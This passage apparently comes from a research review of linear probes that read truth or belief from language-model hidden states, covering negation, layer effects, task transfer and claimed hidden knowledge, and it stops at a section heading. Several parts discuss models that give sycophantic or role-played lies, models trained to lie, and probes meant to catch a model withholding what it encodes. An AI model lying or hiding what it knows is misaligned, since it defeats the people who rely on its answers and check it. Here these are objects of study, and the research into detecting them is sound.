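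*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible explanation for why training would produce a linear direction for truth. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so a model can predict later text better if it tracks whether the preceding statements are true. The paper's one-layer transformer memorised individual facts within a few steps but came to separate true from false linearly only much later. Real text is not sorted this neatly, but the mechanism requires only ordinary next-token training.

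### A direction for truth and a direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

hidden state ≈ average + t·G + t·p·F

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The average is over statements of the same topic and polarity. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along F, true affirmative statements lie further forward than false ones, while for negated statements the order is reversed. Bürger and colleagues find G and F by least squares, minimizing the sum of the approximation's squared errors.

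Suppose that G and F are perpendicular and have length 1. The table gives each statement's position along them, once the average is gone.

| Statement | t | p | Along G (t) | Along F (t·p) | Score, w = G + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Chile | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Chile | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

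A difference-of-means probe trained only on the affirmative statements points along G + F, because both directions separate the true statements from the false ones. It classifies the affirmative statements correctly but scores both negated statements zero. When the training set also includes the negated statements, the true statements average 1 along G and 0 along F, and the false ones average −1 along G and 0 along F. F therefore cancels out, and the probe points along G alone.

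The position along F is 1 for both statements that pair Paris with France. F records whether the statement would be true without the "not", which is very close to the association that Marks and Tegmark had in mind.

If G has length g and F has length f, the affirmative probe gives a negated statement a score of t(g² − f²). The probe works on negations if G is longer, does no better than guessing if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if F is longer. This would explain accuracies below 50%, though the formula applies only loosely to Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers, which were not linear.

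In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Bürger and colleagues learned G and F from all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. G classified both affirmative and negated statements well. F was accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. The researchers found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B.

They then built a classifier on G, with a correction for polarity. On new topics it was 93.9% accurate, no better than logistic regression at 94.5%, which can also find G if its training set contains both polarities. On sentences with "and" and "or", which were absent from the training data, the classifier built on G scored 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%. The gap was larger on role-played lies, such as an estate agent's denial of any problem with a house he knows has hidden termites. On 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies, the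 classifier built on G scored about 95% and logistic regression 79%.

A model encodes more about truth than two directions capture. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They infer that the model also has features that correlate with truth within a single topic.

### How the two directions change from layer to layer

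Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a logistic regression at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had a nearly perfect AUROC on other such statements. On their negations, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

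Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lay along each direction.

| Layer | Share along G (general) | Share along F (flips with "not") | Affirmative probe on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | in transition |
| 16 | larger than F's | shrinking | correct |

These shares fit the formula t(g² − f²). True and false statements are equally common, so the variance along each direction is its squared length. At layer 7 the difference is about 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, so the formula predicts reversed answers. The difference is about zero at layer 12 and positive in later layers.

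Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. This limits the claim in Bürger and colleagues' title but supports their explanation of the failure. It also matches the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in Llama-2. Probe users therefore can't choose a layer from a near-perfect score on one kind of sentence, because layer 4 would have looked as good as layer 16.

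### From one fact to counting and arithmetic

The same study tested whether a truth direction survives when the model has to work something out. The tasks get harder within each group.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | The claims that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany, joined by "and" |
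| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Counting twice, six cities | A similar claim about a list of six: 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

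For the first four tasks, probes trained and tested on the same task became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For longer lists and for arithmetic, they improved in much later layers, and some never became good. Counting over two cities was among the easy tasks, probably because the model can check the two facts separately without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, the AUROC dropped sharply, but it changed little with four or five, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the sentence.

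Transfer to the harder tasks was poor. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the hidden states contained usable information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Transfer to simpler tasks could be very good, even across subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest tasks about cities.

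The results on hard arithmetic are difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the sums, and the false answers were off by at most 10. If a model hasn't computed (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), a probe can't find in its hidden states whether the result is 13. A low score may therefore reflect the limits of the model's arithmetic and be little evidence of how it represents truth. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 on counting is better evidence against a single direction, because the information was present in that case.

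### Asking the model to judge

Most of these experiments present a statement alone and read the hidden state at its full stop. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

The instruction changed the direction the probes found. For the simple tasks about cities, probes trained with it were almost perpendicular to those trained without it, while probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy when the instruction was present. The loss was sharp at certain layers for single facts, large throughout for counting, and milder for arithmetic.

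However, the instruction improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. For probes trained on one operation, the average AUROC on the three simplest tasks about cities rose from 0.96 to 1.0. For probes trained on two operations, transfer was weak without the instruction and reached 0.96 with the instruction. But in the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, the instruction mostly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

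Controls support the idea that being asked to judge makes a difference. Opening with the nonsense "Green table running bright." or with "Read the following sentence." also moved the direction, but by less, and did not improve transfer. Changing the final colon to a full stop had little effect. But keeping the question and dropping "Answer:" gave a direction close to the one for bare statements. The model seems to have to be at the point of answering, not just to have read the question.

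### Different kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within stories ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five generalised well to the other four. This shows that the shared direction is not literal truth, because it also covers statements that are true only within a story.

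The probes failed on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first set, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured some answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. This may not always be lying, since an expert's disagreement is also a reason to change one's mind. For the second set, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted true statements as lies because such statements broke that instruction. On this second set, a probe that tracked literal truth would rank the statements backwards and have an AUROC near 0, so 0.55 means that the probes followed neither the facts nor the instruction.

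Fine-tuning seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version fine-tuned for chat.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. But a probe can do well on every dataset even if the datasets share no feature. Suppose that statements about cities lie at u or −u, depending on whether they are true, and that sycophantic answers lie at v or −v, with u and v perpendicular and of length 1. The weights w = u + v then give a score of 1 to everything true and −1 to everything false, although the two kinds have no feature in common. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may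 be mixtures of specific ones, partly because adding most of the specific directions to the model's computation improved its preference for correct answers, while adding the general one slightly harmed it.

A mixture of this kind should not help on a task that contributed nothing to it, which makes an earlier result more informative. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on many datasets transferred well between tasks.

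There are also truth directions specific to a single domain. After Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions from the hidden states, they could still train an accurate probe for each domain, but its accuracy on the other domains was close to chance. They describe truth as a spectrum, with some directions that work in almost every domain, some in a few and some in only one.

Their study also gives a reason not to read too much into the angle between two probes. The hidden states have 8,192 numbers but vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions, and ordinary cosine similarity counts all 8,192 equally. Ying and colleagues use

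similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores match those of a good probe must itself be good. Still, two nearly perpendicular probes can classify alike, so the low cosines that Poulis and colleagues report matter less than the losses in accuracy that went with them.

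### Statements that models write themselves

Many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements that had about the same probability under the model as the true ones. The best average accuracy for Llama-2-7B was 77% on the new data, compared with 83% on the original data.

They then had each model answer every question in a trivia collection ten times, used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Classifiers trained and tested on the model's own answers averaged between 56% and 59% accuracy across the layers of Llama-2-7B, and about the same for OPT-6.7B. Moving the cut-off did not help.

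This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to catch a model's factual errors, but less clearly one for the idea that probes read beliefs. Servedio and colleagues assume that when a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, it knows the answer and sometimes departs from it. But the model may equally have no settled view, in which case an ideal probe of its credence would give about 0.5 for right and wrong answers alike. The two models in the study are also small and date from 2023 or earlier.

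Changes in wording also cause problems for truth probes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) corrupted the text of statements and tested whether probes still worked. Poulis and colleagues cite the result as further evidence that truth probes are more fragile than earlier work assumed.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

A probe with one direction has to place every statement somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can have too little support for both a claim and its negation. For example, a model could give low credence to both "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses names they invented, and its negation, so the two credences need not add up to 1.

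They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true, false and invented statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They added conformal prediction so that ordinary two-way probes could abstain. This procedure uses held-out examples to turn a score into a set of possible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. The probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false.

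Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and converts their scores into three probabilities with a softmax. It looks at every token of a statement, because the informative token is not always the last one. It outperformed the two-way probes on both the topic it was trained on and new topics. So the models represent something about invented claims that a single direction does not capture.

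The researchers also report that the true and false directions are not opposites, since their cosine similarity is well short of −1. Part of this may come from training each probe to separate one class from the other two. Suppose true statements lie at t, false ones at −t and invented ones at n, with t and n perpendicular and of length 1. A difference-of-means probe for "true against the rest" points along 1.5t − 0.5n, and one for "false against the rest" along −1.5t − 0.5n. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, even though t and −t are exact opposites. If n is three times as long, the similarity is 0. The actual probes are support vector machines, which choose their weights differently, but each must also separate its class from the invented statements.

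It is also unclear whether the "neither" probe detects the lack of a truth value or only unfamiliar names. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with fictional ones that models have probably read about, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They relabelled one group or the other as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true. This number was generally higher when they relabelled the invented statements, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

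Dies and colleagues describe the lost statements as retracted beliefs, but in the experiment with probes, only the labels changed, while the model and its hidden states stayed the same.

### What the labels record

Researchers trained every probe in this section on labelled statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this creates a dilemma. A label records what a person believes or a reference work states. If researchers use only statements that everyone agrees on, then "true", "commonly believed" and "easy to verify online" all fit the labels equally well. If they add disputed statements, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, the labels record the labellers' opinions. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that their probes can't separate truth from common belief.

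Even uncontroversial data contain mistakes. Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts includes "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not clearly true. Such errors favour a probe that tracks what textbooks assert over one that tracks truth, just as labellers' mistakes favour the human simulator.

The training loss shows exactly what a labelled probe estimates. Take all the statements that share some hidden state, and let q be the fraction of them that people labelled true. If the probe outputs p for that state, its average loss is

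−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so at best the probe outputs the probability that a person would label the statement true, given the hidden state. The formula doesn't include the model's own credence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice and can be excellent, but they don't match what he thinks.

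As long as the model agrees with the labellers, we can't tell whether a probe tracks the model's view or theirs. Suppose a model represents both its own view of each claim and what textbooks say, and these differ on 5% of the training statements. If the labels come from textbooks, a probe that tracks the model's view is 95% accurate and one that tracks the textbooks is 100% accurate. Training favours the second probe, which misreports the model's view on the claims where the model disagrees with the textbooks, and those are the claims where someone would want to know its view.

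A probe's mistakes can have more than one cause, so they don't show whether a model has one linear direction for truth. If a probe gives a high score to the false statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo", the model may have the fact wrong, or it may know nothing about Bissau and the probe may be responding to something else. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this example to argue that labels about the world are a poor stand-in for what a model knows. They avoid the problem for one class of statement by inventing cities such as Staakess, whose location no model can have learned. But their true and false labels still come from geographical, medical and dictionary databases, and conformal prediction guarantees only that its prediction set will usually contain the database's answer.

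## Why a probe can disagree with the model's output

A probe trained on claims labeled true or false can classify a claim correctly when the model's output gets it wrong. Some researchers take this as evidence that the model contains knowledge that its output doesn't show. The disagreement can also appear because researchers measured the output badly, or because the probe learned something from the labels that the model never computed.

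### Measuring the gap

Take a question with a right answer a and a wrong answer b. Write s for the probe's score and o for a score based on the model's output probabilities. The probe corrects the output on this pair if

s(a) > s(b) and o(a) < o(b)

The gap over a dataset is the share of right–wrong pairs that the probe ranks correctly, minus the share that the output ranks correctly. Individual pairs that only the probe ranks correctly are weak evidence of a gap, because the probe also makes mistakes where the output is right. If each ranks 70% of pairs correctly, they can disagree on up to 60% of pairs with no gap.

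The size of the gap depends on how researchers score the output. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. Cloze scoring measures the probability of each option's words after the question, without showing the model the other options. Lettered scoring lists all the options as "A.", "B." and so on, and takes the letter with the highest probability. Another method, P(True), uses the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a single proposed answer is correct.

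These scores can contradict one another and the text the model writes. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) injected false statements into three models. One of them, Llama, gave the injected answer to 17 questions about a city, but in 10 of those cases the true answer scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers. So a model can write a false answer while its output probabilities favour the true one, and researchers can detect this without a probe.

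### Four explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the right answer but withholds it | Remove the reason for withholding it, or train a model to lie about facts it knows | The output changes, while the probe's answer stays the same |
| The model imitates an error in its context | Take the errors out of the prompt | The output improves and the gap closes |
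| The output is badly calibrated or sensitive to wording | Fit the output scores to the probe's labelled examples, and try other prompts | The gap shrinks or closes |
| The probe learned the task from its labels | Train on random labels, on the words alone, or on another model's hidden states | The substitute does about as well as the probe |

A probe can disagree with a model's output for more than one reason at once. In the test by Burns and colleagues, for example, the misleading prefix may have disrupted the model as well as led it to imitate the prefix. Role-play can also make a model's answers differ from what it encodes. The cleanest tests for withholding use models that researchers have trained to lie. Researchers need to check for imitation and disruption before concluding that a model is withholding something, because either can cause a disagreement in a model that isn't.

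### What random labels can rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that identified each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave each word one of 45 tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word.

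| Probe | Real task | Random tags | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a good deal.

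If researchers build a control for a truth probe by labeling each statement at random, every probe scores about 50% on new statements, because the training labels carry no information about them. The random labels have to be attached to something that appears in both training and testing, such as the words in Hewitt and Liang's task. Researchers could give each country a random label and apply it to every statement that mentions the country. A probe that did well on this control could also learn from real labels that statements about Chile in the dataset are usually false.

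Two later papers limit what selectivity can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike natural language, because the ideal solution is to only memorise the tags of known words and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states, and low selectivity may only mean that the states make words easy to identify.

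A probe can also have high selectivity because it has learned a pattern in the wording. Suppose that false statements in a dataset tend to contain the word "all". A probe can learn that rule from the real labels without memorising anything, but it can't learn the rule from random labels, so it looks selective. Training a classifier on the words alone would reveal the problem, because that classifier would also do well. Such classifiers can memorise too. In *How High Is 0.6?*, one trained on statements about cities scored only 0.35 on the same statements with "not" inserted, because every pair it had memorised now had the opposite label.

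### Giving the output the same labels

Suppose a model assigns "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to four questions whose correct answers are yes, yes, no and no. With a cut-off of 0.5, the output is 50% accurate, so a perfect probe would beat it by 50 percentage points. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 makes the output 100% accurate too, because it already ranked the questions correctly and was only biased toward "Yes".

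A fair comparison therefore applies Platt scaling to the output, with α and β fitted on the examples that trained the probe:

p = σ(αo + β)

Here o is the output score, such as log[P(Yes)/P(No)]. With a positive α, this can improve accuracy and calibration but not the ranking. A stronger version fits a logistic regression to several output scores, which can also change the ranking.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) distinguishes three kinds of disagreement between a probe and the model's output. In confabulation, the model is unsure of the answer but gives one anyway. In deception, the probe assigns high probability to the right answer, while the output assigns high probability to a wrong one. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some kinds of input and the output is more accurate on others.

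Of the patterns of disagreement that Liu, Casper and colleagues describe, only the one they call deception looks like withholding, and even that name describes a pair of scores rather than an intention. They found that in many cases the probes were more accurate because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. If the output gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.55, the probe counts as correct and the output as wrong, though neither is confident. In some cases the probe and the output did well on different inputs, and combining them raised accuracy further. The study used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are far weaker than current models, so its results don't establish how often the deception pattern occurs in current models.

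Later work has measured how much hidden states add to the information in the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models, and that scores based on the output could not recover the rest. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first fits a detector to output information and then adds the hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, adding them improved the detector for Llama by 0.039, even when the baseline included the full text of the response. Hidden states seem to add some information, but much less than a probe's raw score suggests.

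A medical study shows why even a real addition can be hard to interpret. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tests predictions about cancer patients. The output matrix contains one row for each of the two answer tokens, and the difference between these rows gives an answer direction u. A hidden state's position along u almost exactly reproduced the model's answer, with a correlation of 0.988. The researchers removed that component from every hidden state,

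h′ = h − (h·u)u/(u·u)

and trained a probe on what was left. Its AUROC was 0.860, against 0.846 for the model's answer. The probe was therefore doing more than recalibrating the answer. But the hidden states also encode facts about the patient, and labels that record who died can teach a probe to weigh those facts better than the model does. The model need not have represented the better prediction anywhere.

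In the same study, adding the records of similar patients to the prompt made the model's answers worse, and a probe trained on the new hidden states beat those answers by 0.049. But the probe did no better than the model's answers to the original prompt. Someone who tested only the longer prompt might have concluded that the model was hiding knowledge, when a simpler prompt would have elicited it.

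Researchers can also misread P(True). *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a widely available implementation that looks up the probability of "True" at a point where the model is about to write something else. On all 500 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B's most likely next token was an answer letter from A to D. The resulting score identified the Qwen3 models' correct answers no better than chance. Ending the prompt with "The possible answer is (" and comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" raised the AUROC by 0.129. A probe compared with the faulty score would have appeared to find a lot of hidden knowledge.

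### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. For one question and one scoring method,

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K measures how well a score ranks correct answers to a single question above incorrect ones, like an AUROC. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal states has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers could test only a few of these output scores.

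In one of their examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Gemma-2-9B for six candidate answers, two of which are acceptable.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
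| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it gets three pairs right. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so it gets five of the eight right, or 0.625. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its relative gap over the best output score is (1 − 0.625)/0.625 = 60%.

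However, the probe scores both right answers below 0.5. If these scores were credences, they would mean that "Volvo Buses" is probably wrong and that "Volvo" is almost certainly wrong. K measures only the order of the answers, so a perfect K does not show that the model believes the right one.

Gekhman and colleagues applied the measure to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model, graded them with another language model, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The average relative gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B, or about 40% across the three models. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

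Adding missing answers biases the comparison against the probability of writing an answer, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples is bound to have a low probability. The reported gaps mostly avoid this problem because they compare the probe with the best output score, which was P(True) in every setting. P(True) doesn't depend on whether the model would have produced the answer unprompted.

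Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't explain much of this. Their counts for questions about spouses imply more than 200 distinct candidates per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. They compare the result to having a word on the tip of your tongue. The result is evidence that the model can recognise an answer it doesn't recall, since the probe reads hidden states computed after the model has processed the candidate.

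Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. Choosing the most probable sample gave 22.3%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer when one was available. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, choosing with the probe gave 32.0% accuracy.

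To avoid teaching the probe facts, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and other entities in the training questions separate from those in the test questions. Classifiers trained on the words alone, or on the model's input vectors for those words, were about 50% accurate on new questions, compared with 64% for the probe. The researchers also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than detect whether the model knew the subject.

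The comparison still favours the probe because it learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores used no labels. Recalibrating a single score would not help, because K depends only on order. A logistic regression that combined the output scores, trained on the same 2,000 questions, would be a fairer comparison. The 40% gap is good evidence that hidden states contain usable information about the right answer, but until someone runs that test, it is a less reliable measure of how much the model's outputs leave out.

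### Truth, difficulty or recall

K has an advantage over the usual AUROC because it compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, with equally many of each. A probe that detects only difficulty will rank a random right answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time and tie 18% of the time. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it gives every answer to the same question the same score. Its K is zero because K doesn't count ties.

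A probe meant to detect true answers may instead detect whether the model is likely to succeed, and this seems to occur in real data. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal immediately after the question, when a probe could predict likely success but the model had not yet written an answer to classify as true. The signal weakened as the model wrote and peaked again at the tokens that spelled out the exact answer.

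*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares how well hidden states and simple features of the prompt predict whether a model's answer is correct. One of these features was the question's category, and the share of correct answers ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% across categories. Adding the hidden state to the simple features improved the prediction by only 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within the noise. The paper points out that a model must represent its decision to refuse a question, because it makes that decision, but need not represent whether its answer is correct.

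In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own correctness that isn't available from outside the model. They trained two probes to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, one on the model's own hidden states for that question and the other on a different model's. On the full test sets, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. In mathematics, even a probe on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions, did as well.

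The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, though, which could hide a real advantage for a model's own states. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own states then did slightly better, typically from layers 10 to 15 onward. In a version of the experiment with four models, their AUROC on trivia questions was 0.015 to 0.034 higher, averaged over layers. They still had no advantage on mathematical questions.

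Part of that factual advantage may come from how the test works. Where only one of the two models succeeds, a probe that detects the other model's success will always be wrong about the first model's. But this can happen only if hidden states carry a signal specific to the model that produced them, so the result still supports the idea that models have some private information about factual recall. The result is about whether a model will answer correctly, and is weaker evidence of whether the model can tell a particular true answer from a false one.

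Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. They separate false answers that draw on associations learned in training from those with no such basis. As an example of the first kind, a model might wrongly name Chicago as the birthplace of a politician closely associated with that city. The hidden states for these errors largely overlapped with those for true answers, so standard detectors failed on them. Errors with no basis in learned associations formed distinct clusters and were easy to detect.

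If a model has a false belief, its hidden state should resemble its state for a true one. This resemblance makes mistakes harder to catch, but it isn't clearly a problem for reading beliefs. Reading beliefs is still difficult because strong recall isn't the same as belief. A model can strongly associate a person with a city without believing that the person was born there.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that use similar skills, such as different tests of factual recall, but not between tasks that use different skills. They concluded that models have several signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. A gap between a probe and the model's output on trivia is therefore weak evidence of a gap on other kinds of task, such as mathematics or common sense.

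### A large gap against cloze scoring

Armstrong and colleagues argue that models encode more about correctness than their outputs reflect. A direction fitted on fifty labelled questions was more accurate than the model's output by 9.7 to 32.0 percentage points on a science test, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.7% using the output and 80.4% using the direction.

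Those comparisons used cloze scoring, with each option's log probability averaged over its tokens. This score depends on how natural an option's wording is as well as whether it is correct, and the model cannot compare the options. Part of the lead may therefore reflect a weak baseline rather than anything the model failed to express. Lettered scoring removes both problems, but the order of the options can affect it. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* therefore runs the options in both original and reversed order.

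The labels may also explain part of the lead on TruthfulQA. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted on science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, while one fitted on fifty TruthfulQA questions improved it by 38 to 45. Most of the gain therefore required labels from the same dataset. The direction may have picked up how the right answers in TruthfulQA tend to be phrased, though a separate signal for common misconceptions would produce the same pattern.

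The direction also failed on answers that a model wrote. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever the five included one. They attributed the failure to the difference in format between the long generated answers and the short ones used to fit the direction.

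The weakness of cloze scoring matters less for the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because in their strongest baseline the model judged each candidate answer. But it judged them one at a time, and nobody has yet shown how much of the 40% gap would remain if the model were given all the candidates together and had to choose.

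## Whose belief the probe reads under personas and changed contexts

Around 1500, nearly every European scholar believed that the Sun orbits the Earth. A current language model has very probably learned both that this claim is false and that people once believed it. If a probe gives the claim a high score, the score could reflect what the model treats as true in every context, what follows from the preceding text, what the current speaker would believe, or what most people say. The table shows the expected score in each case.

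| Text before "The Sun orbits the Earth" | Model's view across contexts | What follows from the text | Speaker's view | What most people say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | low | low | no speaker | low |
| "Suppose that the Earth never moves." | low | high | low | low |
| A prompt to speak as a scholar in 1500 | low | low | high | low today, high in 1500 |
| A prompt to speak as Aristarchus, an ancient Greek who put the Sun at the centre | low | low | low | low today, high in his time |

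When a statement has no earlier text, every expected score is low, so we can't tell from high accuracy on such statements which of the four a probe has found.

A model may represent several viewpoints at once. The experiments with Alice could not separate her opinion from a word in the prompt. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) instead used stories in which a character's belief could differ from the facts, and found that linear probes could decode both.

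### A premise before the claim

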